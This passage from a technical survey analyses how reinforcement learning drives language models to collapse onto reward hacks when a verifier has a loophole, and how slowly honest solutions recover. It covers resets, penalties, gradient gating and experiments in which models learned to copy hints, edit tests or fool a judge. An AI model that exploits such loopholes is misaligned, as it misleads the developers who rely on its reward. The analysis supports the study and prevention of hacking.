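Suppose a prompt has one honest solution with probability $p$, one hack with probability $h$, and rejected answers with total probability $n$. With the loophole open, the honest solution and the hack both earn 1. The average reward is $1-n$, so both have an advantage of $n$, and

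$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{p} = (h - p)\,n$$

The hack and the honest solution earn the same reward, so their starting probabilities determine which one training favors. If the hack is more common, its lead grows for as long as the policy still produces failures. By the same equation, the hack's probability falls if the honest solution is more common.

The table follows a base model that starts with 5% honest solutions, 10% hacks and 85% rejected answers. It assumes the rejected answers are so varied that no single answer's logit moves much.

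| Time | Accepted | Hack | Honest | Hacks per honest solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| 9 | 30% | 24% | 6.1% | 4 |
| 14 | 50% | 45% | 5.2% | 9 |
| 28 | 90% | 89% | 1.2% | 77 |
| 124 | 99% | 98.9% | 0.12% | 840 |
| 1,030 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.012% | 8,500 |

The honest solution's logit rises throughout training, but its probability falls after the second row because the hack's logit rises faster and the probabilities must sum to 1. Late in the run, the honest probability is about 12% of the failure rate, so each tenfold cut in the failure rate also cuts the honest probability tenfold. The last step, from 99% to 99.9% acceptance, adds less than one percentage point of reward and brings the policy almost to the one in the running example.

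With many responses of each kind, $h$ and $p$ in the equation are replaced by the average probability of a single hack and of a single honest solution, weighted by how often each occurs. This can favour hacks. Suppose 60% of a policy's responses are honest but divide evenly among 100 different programs, while one hack accounts for 30%. The two averages are 0.6% for honest solutions and 30% for the hack, so the hack gains although honest solutions are twice as common. A hack that takes the same form every time has this advantage because honest solutions vary. The effect is probably weaker in a language model, where an update that makes one program more likely also makes similar programs more likely.

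### Once the loophole closes, recovery takes about 1/(2p)

Now suppose the developer repairs the reward, so that the hack earns 0, and that the policy produces only the honest solution and the hack. As in the earlier two-response example, the honest solution's logit rises at $p(1-p)$. The hack's falls at the same speed, which gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)$$

Integrating this from a small $p$ to even odds gives a time of about $1/(2p)$. For the collapsed policy, that is 5,009 units, half of which are spent on the first doubling, from 0.01% to 0.02%. Starting from the base model's 5%, with the remaining probability on one wrong answer, it takes 12 units. If the collapsed policy's remaining probability is spread over many different hacks instead of one, the time approaches $1/p$, or 10,000 units.

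Stopping early therefore makes recovery much shorter. In the table's run, recovery would take about 430 units if the loophole were closed at 99% acceptance, compared with about 4,300 at 99.9%.

A partial repair slows recovery further. If the hack still earns $1-\Delta$, the right-hand side is multiplied by $\Delta$ and recovery time becomes about $1/(2\Delta p)$. A verifier that catches the hack on one draw in ten has $\Delta = 0.1$, so the collapsed policy needs 50,000 units. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound that is also inversely proportional to the reward gap and to the best response's starting probability.

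Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of training eventually reaches the best response. After $t$ steps at a learning rate of 0.4, the policy's reward is within $1/(c^2 t)$ of the maximum, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best response has during training. This bound is very loose here. With $c = 0.0001$, it guarantees a reward within one half of the maximum only after 200 million steps, while the exact solution gets there in about 12,500. If the loophole is open, the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that only hacks, because that policy already has the maximum reward.

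### Why GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group

These equations use the exact gradient, which accounts for every possible response, whereas GRPO estimates it from a group of samples. Whether the loophole is open or closed, a group of eight hacks gives GRPO no signal because all eight get the same reward. While the loophole is open and no failures are left, the exact gradient is also zero, so larger groups cannot help. Once the loophole is closed, the exact gradient points toward the honest solution, but GRPO gets that signal only from the one group in 1,250 that contains an honest solution.

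Dividing by the standard deviation makes each burst stronger. With groups of eight, it multiplies the average speed at small $p$ by $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, and shortens the expected recovery from 5,000 units to about 1,900. The number of draws before the first honest solution stays the same.

While some responses are still rejected, GRPO favours the more common type of accepted response, just as the exact gradient does. In a group of six hacks, one honest solution and one rejected answer, all seven accepted responses have the same advantage, but the hack gets six times as much total reinforcement as the honest solution because it appears six times.

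### Coverage can collapse while reward rises

Huang and colleagues prove that a small difference in reward does not prevent collapse. A policy could therefore collapse into a hack even when an honest solution earns slightly more and the best policy is honest. This is an inference, because it treats the near-optimal response in their theorem as a lightly penalised hack, and the theorem does not mention hacking.

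They analyse REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that underlies PPO and GRPO, on a single prompt:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Near-optimal | $1 - 3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\varepsilon$ others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The developer will tolerate a shortfall in reward of $\varepsilon$, which is at most 1/64. Response coverage starts at 6. Training uses exact gradients, a separate logit for each response, and any learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5. It may also include a penalty of any strength for moving away from the starting policy.

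Suppose that from step $T$ onward the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. Then at some earlier step its coverage must have satisfied

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})} < \mathcal{C} \le 3\,e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

and reaching the target must have taken at least

$$T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

steps. Expected reward rises at every step of the decline in coverage, so a developer watching the reward would see only progress. Without the penalty, the minimum number of steps is even larger, $\frac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$.

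The first phase of the proof closely resembles the open-loophole case. Half of the responses earn nothing at the start, so the average reward is well below the rewards of both good responses, and their advantages are almost equal. The near-optimal response is twice as common as the best one, so its logit rises faster. Its advantage stays positive until failures are only about $3\varepsilon$ times as common as the best response. In the second phase, the best response must recover from a tiny probability with an advantage of only about $3\varepsilon$, so recovery is slow, as it is after a partial repair.

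For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the near-optimal response earns 0.997. Coverage then worsens from 6 to between about 390 and 8,100, and without the penalty, training needs more than $10^{25}$ steps. The guarantee weakens quickly as the gap between the rewards grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lower limit on coverage is 1.7, which is below the starting value of 6, so it doesn't show that coverage worsens. The theorem guarantees a worsening only if the second reward is within about 0.013 of the first. For a coverage of 10,000, as in the running example, the rewards must be within 0.0015. For reward hacking, the guarantee therefore applies only when the verifier almost never catches hacks.

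Slow recovery also occurs outside that narrow range. In one example, Huang and colleagues widened the gap to 0.2 and lowered the best response's starting probability to 1/16. With a penalty and a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364, after a long plateau.

The penalty is too weak to preserve the base model's coverage. It works like a bonus on each response's reward, equal to the penalty strength $\beta$ times the log of how much rarer the response has become. But $\beta$ must be small, because a large $\beta$ would keep the policy too close to its starting point to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. The proof shows that $\beta$ can be at most $3\varepsilon/\ln 4$, which is 0.0022 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. A response that has become 100 times rarer then gets a bonus of only 0.01, and the update multiplies this bonus by the response's tiny probability.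 By the time the penalty has a strong effect, coverage is already exponentially bad. To address this, Huang and colleagues use a strong penalty and periodically reset its reference policy to the current policy.

A fixed reference policy helps more clearly when the loophole is fully open. Hacks and honest solutions then earn the same reward, so the policy that best balances reward against the penalty keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy. In the table's example, a third of accepted responses would be honest. The pull toward those proportions is again proportional to $p$, so the penalty works much better before a collapse than after one.

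### The corner trap

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe what happens near a "corner", where one suboptimal response has almost all of the probability. Responses worse than this dominant response pull the average reward below the dominant response's own reward, which gives it a positive advantage. Its probability is close to 1, so it receives nearly all of that advantage, while the best response receives only a small fraction of its own. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping.

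An example from Mei and colleagues has three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Their starting probabilities are 1%, 5% and 94%, so the policy fails most of the time at first. The average reward is 0.149, which gives the two good responses advantages of 0.851 and 0.751. Multiplying each advantage by its starting probability gives a speed of 0.0085 for the best response and 0.038 for the second-best. The policy moves toward the second-best response and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it. When Mei and colleagues instead started the best response at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps.

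They also give the condition for escape in the three-response case. The best response starts to rise for good once its probability, divided by that of the worst response, reaches

$$\frac{r_2 - r_3}{2(r_1 - r_2)}$$

The threshold in the example is 4, but it would be about 45 if the second reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9. Mei and Osband measured the effect of the gap by starting near the second-best response and shrinking the gap from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew faster than one over the gap. Slow recovery from a small $p$ would by itself make the escape time proportional to one over the gap, so the additional growth reflects the trap.

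Mei and Osband, like Huang and colleagues, do not discuss hacks. If the second-best response stands for a partly penalised hack, the trap requires that the policy still produces failures and that the hack earns more than they do. After a complete repair, hacks no longer earn more than failures. Both earn zero, so the hacks' advantage can never be positive, though learning still starts slowly when $p$ is small. After a partial repair, the hack still earns more than failures, so a policy that still fails often can drift toward it again.

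A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, which could help or hurt recovery. Mei and Osband tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. They first trained a small network to give every image the same fixed label, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it for 10,000 steps with ordinary policy gradient. Over 100 runs per setting, the final error rose steadily with the length of the first stage. A deeper collapse was therefore also harder to undo in a real network, though this one had only ten possible responses. Their proposed remedy, Delightful Policy Gradient, gives less weight to rare responses with negative advantages.

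Tasks with many steps can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, build a chain of states with at most three actions in each. Training starts from a policy that chooses evenly among the actions, begins episodes evenly across all states, and uses exact gradients. The number of steps needed to come within 0.07 of the best average value is still at least

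$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Each key state has to wait for earlier ones, and its learning time is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Twenty places along the chain, the exponents multiply to about 58.

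The distribution mismatch coefficient is at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ in this construction, so good state coverage does not prevent the delay. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, and the bound does not predict how long a typical agent task takes to learn. It does show that policy gradients are not guaranteed to recover quickly from a reasonable start.

### When the hacked share grows in a model with shared parameters

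Separate logits make hacks gain only if they already lead. A language model changes all of its responses through the same parameters, and Moya and colleagues derive a condition that covers this case. They keep the loophole open and follow the exact gradient. Write $a$ for the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $q$ for the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For honest solutions ($G$), hacks ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$), let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the gradients of the log of each group's total probability. Then

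$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

and the hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the brackets is positive.

Hack bias, which is never negative, arises because hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. A larger share therefore strengthens the push toward more hacks. Leakage can have either sign, and is positive when the change that favours honest solutions over rejected answers also favours hacks over honest solutions. For example, learning to produce output in the format the tests expect might help a model's hacks even more than its honest solutions.

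With one honest solution, one hack and separate logits, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is $2q$. The condition becomes $q > 1/2$, and the full expression reduces to the earlier $(h-p)n$. Shared parameters can move that threshold. If leakage is positive, hacks gain however small their starting share is.

A growing hacked share need not reduce the number of honest solutions, because total acceptance grows too. A second result from Moya and colleagues says when it does. Reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

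$$a\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. In the run shown in the table, the gain exceeds the loss until acceptance reaches about 30%, after which the loss is larger.

Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulated task with shared parameters. When hacks started as half of the accepted responses, correctness fell from the beginning. When they started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it rose throughout the run. In the 30% run, the hacked share grew from the start, but it would have shrunk if the hack and the honest solution each had their own logit. A developer therefore cannot assume that honest solutions are safe because they outnumber hacks, and needs an audit to check.

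They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but errors in the earlier ones, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

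If the two kinds of accepted answer started out about equally common, separate logits would have kept their probabilities roughly equal. The steep fall in correctness suggests that shared parameters pushed the policy toward copying, although sampling noise can also make one kind more common than the other. On average, 2.2% of answers are correct, so response coverage over honest solutions is at least 45.

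## The case for relying on the model's own samples

The base model in the running example solves its prompt one time in twenty before training. Ordinary updates destroy that ability by favouring whichever accepted response is already most likely. If a different method preserved the honest solutions, the model could learn the task from its own samples, and the developer would not need worked examples or a second model. This requires the base model to cover honest solutions and training to protect that coverage.

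Huang and colleagues call an algorithm *coverage-preserving* if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs to get close to the maximum reward grows only polynomially with the base model's response coverage. REINFORCE fails this standard because its coverage can collapse even from a good start. They prove that a family of algorithms that repeatedly reset the reference policy meets it.

### Mirror descent with reference resets

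A penalty for diverging from a fixed base model is either too strong for the policy to improve much or too weak to protect honest solutions. Resets keep the penalty strong but change the policy it is measured against.

The general method, approximate policy mirror descent, works in rounds. Each round makes the current policy $\pi_t$ the new reference, then trains towards the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving $\pi_t$. The penalty is $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log of how much likelier the new policy makes its own responses than the reference does. The target of the round is

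$$\pi^{\star}_{\eta,t}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty and a short step. If the loophole is closed and every round reaches its target exactly, each round multiplies the odds of an honest solution by $e^{\eta}$. With $\eta = 1$, this gives:

| Rounds | Honest share, starting from the base model | Honest share, starting from the collapsed policy | Draws per honest solution, collapsed start |
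| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.03% | 3,700 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 6 | 96% | 3.9% | 26 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 69% | 1.5 |

With mirror descent, reaching even odds takes about $9.2/\eta$ rounds from the collapsed policy and $2.9/\eta$ from the base model. The ordinary gradient takes about 5,000 units of time from the collapsed policy and 12 from the base model, because it scales each response's update by the response's current probability. The mirror descent target does not include this factor, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. In general, the shortfall in reward after $t$ exact rounds is at most $\log \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$.

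### How accurate each round has to be

A real learner only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues' central theorem says how close it must get. Over $T$ rounds, the KL divergence of each new policy from its target must be at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{64\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}\,T^2 \log(eT)}$$

The final policy is then within $\log(2\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$ of the maximum reward. For most prompts, every policy during training also keeps at least half of the base model's probability of producing an optimal response.

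The tolerance takes this form because losing a rare response changes the KL divergence very little. Deleting a response of probability $p$ changes the divergence by only about $p$, so a tolerance above $p$ would allow the learner to lose the response entirely. Shrinking the response's probability by a fraction $\delta$ changes the divergence by about $p\delta^2/2$. Because these losses compound, keeping the response over $T$ rounds requires a $\delta$ of at most roughly $1/T$ in each round, which is why the tolerance depends on $T^2$.

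These requirements are severe. To get within 0.1 of the maximum with $\eta = 1$, the base model needs 37 rounds, each accurate to about one part in eight million. The collapsed policy needs 100 rounds, each accurate to one part in 36 billion.

The guarantee for "most prompts" is also weaker than it sounds, because the theorem only ensures a share of at least $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{\log(eT)})$, which is 77% of prompts for 37 rounds and 79% for 100. A few of the remaining prompts could still make the average response coverage very poor.

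Huang and colleagues also prove a complete guarantee for a variant of PPO. In each round it draws a batch from $\pi_t$, takes many gradient steps on that batch with a KL penalty towards $\pi_t$, and then resets. With $\eta = 1/B$, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward with probability at least $1-\delta$ using

$$N_{\text{step}} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}B^3}{\varepsilon^3}\right), \qquad N_{\text{sample}} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}B^3\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3}\right)$$

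where $\tilde{O}$ hides logarithmic factors. The result assumes a simplified model in which $d$ fixed features of a response determine both its logit and its reward, each as a weighted sum, and $B$ measures the size of the features and reward weights. This assumption matters for hacking. If the features do not distinguish an honest solution from a hack, no weighted sum of them can express the repaired reward, and the guarantee does not apply.

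Both bounds are proportional to coverage, so the upper limits on steps and samples are 500 times higher for the collapsed policy than for the base model. A second variant clips large probability ratios and works for more general policies, but its guarantee assumes that the learner can solve each round's optimisation problem.

Practitioners already use resets, though for another reason. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the ProRL recipe periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, because the penalty for leaving a fixed reference dominates training after a few hundred steps. Huang and colleagues note that common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch, whereas their theory requires solving each round fairly accurately before starting the next.

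*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets on models that summarised Reddit posts. A learned reward model supplied the training reward, and a stronger one judged the results against reference summaries. Resets raised GRPO's win rate from 62% to 78% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 54% to 70% for one with half a billion. A third model gained 8 points, and a fourth did not improve. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty in two of three model sizes. Neither experiment measured whether rare correct solutions survived.

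### The first honest solution still takes 10,000 draws

The estimate of $9.2/\eta$ rounds covers only optimisation. The learner must also sample an honest solution before it can identify it as honest and raise its odds, which takes 10,000 draws on average from the collapsed policy. Until a batch contains an honest solution, the gradient is zero for both the PPO variant and GRPO, so the policy does not change.

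Seeing one honest solution in each of ten rounds would take about 16,000 draws, nearly 14,000 of them in the first two rounds. The accuracy that the theorem requires takes far more than one honest solution per round, so the actual number of draws would be higher. Resets make good use of honest solutions once the policy produces them, but they don't make the first one appear any sooner.

### Giving rare successes more weight

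Another way to protect rare solutions is to change how much each sampled response counts. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each term of the update by a gate

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U\,\ell}{\tau}\right), \qquad \ell = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $U$ is the advantage, $\ell$ is the surprisal (large for responses the policy rarely gives), and $\tau$ is a temperature that Osband sets to 1. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is near 1 for a rare success, near 0 for a rare failure, and about one half for familiar responses.

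Mei and Osband show that the gate removes the trap in which failures make a mediocre response look good. In their analysis the temperature goes to zero, so that the gate discards every response with a negative advantage. They assume $K$ responses with distinct rewards, one of which starts with almost all of the probability, and require the best response to hold at least a $1/K$ share of the rest. The best response then either overtakes the dominant one, or the policy leaves the region near the corner, within a time of

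$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{dominant})}{\pi_0(\text{best})}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards and $\varepsilon_0$ is the starting probability of everything except the dominant response. In the three-response example where the ordinary gradient took more than 7,000 steps, the gated version escaped much faster. In the test on handwritten digits, its final error stayed flat however long the network had first trained on a wrong label.

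The bound is logarithmic in the ratio of probabilities, but it also contains $1/\varepsilon_0$. After the collapse in the running example, only the honest solution lies outside the hack, so $\varepsilon_0$ equals $p$ and the bound is about 740,000 units of time. Recovery actually takes about 5,000 units, the same as with the ordinary gradient. With the loophole closed, the honest solution's gate is almost exactly 1, so it barely changes the update. The gate speeds up escape by suppressing failures that earn less than the dominant response, and this example has no such failures. It should help more after a partial repair, when hacks still earn something and the policy still fails often.

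The gate also does little for hard prompts. Osband notes that the ordinary gradient weights each prompt by its probability of success $p$, so easy prompts dominate. With a baseline of zero, the gate changes that weight to $p/(1+p)$, which at most doubles a hard prompt's weight relative to an easy one. The flat errors on digits therefore need another explanation, which may be lower noise, since Osband also proves that the gate reduces the noise from rare wrong answers.

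The gate can hurt learning when situations share parameters. Mei and Osband construct a task with two equally likely situations and a single parameter that sets the probability of an action in both. The action earns +10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and not taking it earns 0. The ordinary gradient correctly drives the action's probability to zero. With the gate at zero temperature, learning stops at a probability of 1/11 because the gate discards the large negative signal.

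The same calculation applies to rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose that editing the test file is right on only 10% of prompts, and that the policy cannot distinguish those prompts from the rest. With the zero-temperature gate, the policy ends up editing tests 10% of the time, while the best policy never edits them. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the method as deliberately biased and unusually sensitive to the scale and baseline of the advantage. GRPO sets both from the rewards in each group, so combining it with this method would need care.

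### Experiments on base-model coverage

None of these methods can help if the base model never produces a solution. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this directly. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quote about a box of chocolates. For each model they also made two variants before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one on data in which a fifth of the examples were the quote, and trained the other to avoid it. The table gives the probability of the quote before and after reinforcement learning, from 10,000 samples each:

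| Model | Unmodified | Quote made likelier | Quote suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0% → 0% |

Every model that started at 3.5% or above learned the quote almost perfectly. Those that started below 0.5% made little progress, and those that started at zero made none. A model measured at zero may still have a small chance of success, since a policy with a 0.01% success rate, as in the running example, would produce no successes in 10,000 samples 37% of the time.

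They repeated the design on a problem that asks for the number of integer pairs satisfying an equation, taken from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 samples before training and 10.2% afterwards. A variant already trained on the correct answer went from 26.6% to 85.9%, and a suppressed variant stayed at zero. A starting rate near 4% was enough for the quote but not for this problem, so the starting probability alone does not determine the outcome.

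The result changed when a second language model gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. The unmodified model reached 92.2%, but the suppressed model still never gave the right answer, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. A model can therefore learn a task it rarely completes if it is rewarded for progress, but each partial reward also gives it something new to exploit. Even on the quote, the variant that already knew the line reproduced it less exactly when trained with a reward for near misses than with a reward for the full quote.

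The experiments cover one quote and one problem, and Clay and colleagues suppressed the behaviour by fine-tuning, not by letting a model collapse into reward hacking. The comparison is still useful for a developer deciding where to start again.

### Continue, or restart from the base model

Once the developer has repaired the reward, training can continue from the collapsed policy or restart from an earlier one. The run described in the previous section, which began with 5% honest solutions and 10% hacks, gives a sense of what is at stake:

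| Starting point | Honest share | Draws per honest solution | Mirror descent rounds to even odds ($\eta = 1$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5% | 20 | 2.9 |
| Checkpoint at 30% acceptance | 6.1% | 16 | 2.7 |
| Checkpoint at 90% acceptance | 1.2% | 83 | 4.4 |
| Checkpoint at 99% acceptance | 0.12% | 830 | 6.7 |
| Checkpoint at 99.9% acceptance | 0.012% | 8,300 | 9.0 |

Starting from an early checkpoint takes about as many rounds as starting from a late one, but 500 times fewer draws. The best checkpoint here is slightly later than the base model, because honest solutions became more common before they declined. Finding it requires auditing saved checkpoints, since the reward kept rising even as honest solutions peaked and began to decline.

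The experimental results support this. In Clay and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Qwen2-7B learned the quote, but its suppressed copy did not. Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini solved far more problems when trained without the loophole from the start than it did after its collapse. The first case amounts to restarting under a repaired reward. Neither team continued training a collapsed policy after a repair, so the disadvantage of continuing remains an estimate.

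Continuing to train the collapsed policy preserves whatever else it learned during the run. That may justify the extra sampling when the collapse is shallow or affects only a few prompts. Restarting helps only if the base model covers the task. Qwen3-8B produced no quotes before training, so restarting it would achieve nothing. Restarting with the loophole still open would repeat the collapse, because the base model still produces more hacks than honest solutions.

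### Staying close to a trusted policy

A developer might instead prevent the collapse by penalising distance from a trusted policy, one whose behaviour is acceptable. If the loophole is open, the optimal policy under a KL penalty produces hacks and honest solutions in the same proportions as the trusted policy. This follows from a formula that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives.

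Results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with a small language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a tuned KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. With a penalty on the size of the gradient instead, it rose to 67.8%.

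Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Such a small coefficient fails because even if the trusted policy produces a hack only once in a million responses, the penalty for always using it is about 0.014, against a reward of 1. Adding the gradient penalty delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

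Their own remedy first trains the model briefly on clean examples, then restricts later updates to the main directions in which those examples changed the parameters. It kept the true reward above 0.5 after two passes. They describe the study as preliminary. Because the method needs clean examples, it does not rely on the model's own samples alone.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence in place of KL. For whole responses it is

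$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

It averages the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm, so it punishes responses that the trusted policy almost never gives much more heavily. They count a policy as hacking if optimising the imperfect reward $\tilde R$ leaves it with less true reward $R$ than the trusted policy. If the two rewards have a correlation $\rho > 0$ on the trusted policy's own responses, then

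$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

where $J$ is expected reward and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the trusted policy. If the right side is positive, the true reward must have improved. Maximising the right side amounts to maximising the imperfect reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

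For the base model with 5% honest solutions and 10% hacks, the correlation is 0.55 and $\lambda$ is 0.30. The base model scores 0.15 on the penalised objective, and a policy that always hacks scores 0.10. The maximum is 0.29, achieved by a policy whose responses are always accepted and which keeps the base model's ratio of one honest solution to two hacks. The penalty rules out the collapse, but two thirds of this policy's responses are still hacks.

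Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than KL for a language model, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81. The trusted policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. The choice of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps, where they compared the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, neither penalty beat the trusted policy when applied to actions alone, but a penalty on both situations and actions came close to training on the true reward. This is relevant to agents because small changes at each step can add up to very different outcomes.

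Any such penalty treats rare good responses like rare bad ones. If the trusted policy almost never solves the task, a chi-squared penalty discourages learning to solve it as strongly as it discourages an unusual hack. A collapsed policy cannot serve as the trusted one either, because while the loophole is open, the verifier accepts everything the collapsed policy produces, so the reward is constant and cannot correlate with anything.

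### Resets with an open loophole

With the loophole open, exact mirror descent multiplies the probabilities of honest solutions and hacks by the same factor. Honest solutions would therefore grow from the base model's 5% to 33%, and hacks from 10% to 67%, whereas the ordinary gradient leaves 0.012% honest solutions when 99.9% of responses are accepted. This is an inference from the formula, but it suggests that accurate resets could prevent the collapse even before anyone finds the loophole. They would not reduce hacking, and the theorem guarantees only that the total probability of accepted responses, honest or hacked, is preserved.

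The protection disappears if hacks earn even slightly more reward than honest solutions, as may happen when a language model is the judge. Ackermann and colleagues show that the ideal policy after $i$ rounds of resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty $i$ times weaker. Suppose a hack earns 0.1 more than an honest solution and $\eta = 1$. With a fixed reference, the ratio of hacks to honest solutions can grow by a factor of 1.1, but after 50 resets it has grown by a factor of about 150.

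The timing of the first reset also matters. In Deng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, the visible reward levelled off near its maximum within about 50 steps, so a recipe that first resets the reference after a few hundred steps would set it to the hacking policy. The penalty would then discourage a return to the base model's behaviour. The guarantee would also restart from the collapsed policy, so it would preserve only half of that policy's 0.01% probability of an honest solution. Restoring the base model as the reference would make the penalty favour the base model's behaviour again, but the training responses would still come from the collapsed policy, with one honest solution in 10,000.

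## The case for exploration bonuses

The collapsed policy needs 10,000 draws on average to produce its first honest solution. Reference resets do not reduce that number, but an exploration bonus could, by giving extra reward or extra sampling weight to responses unlike those the learner has already seen. In small problems, a bonus provably removes the dependence on $p$. A language model has far too many possible responses for the textbook method, and most substitutes add the bonus to the reward, so it can only act on responses the policy has already produced.

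### Optimism in small and linear problems

Exploration bonuses rest on the same optimism as GOLF: assume that an option with an uncertain reward is as good as it plausibly could be, and try it. The classic method, UCB (upper confidence bound), tries every option once and from then on picks the one with the highest sum of average reward and bonus. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the bonus

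$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the learner has sampled answer $a$ to question $x$.

UCB picks from a list of options and ignores the policy's probabilities. On a prompt with one hack and one honest solution, it therefore tries the honest solution within two turns, even if the collapsed policy gives that solution a probability of 0.0001. But a language model has too many possible responses to list, about $10^{470}$ in the earlier example.

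*Elliptical* bonuses avoid the list by describing each response with a vector $h$ of $d$ numerical features. Given earlier responses with features $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the novelty of a new one is

$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

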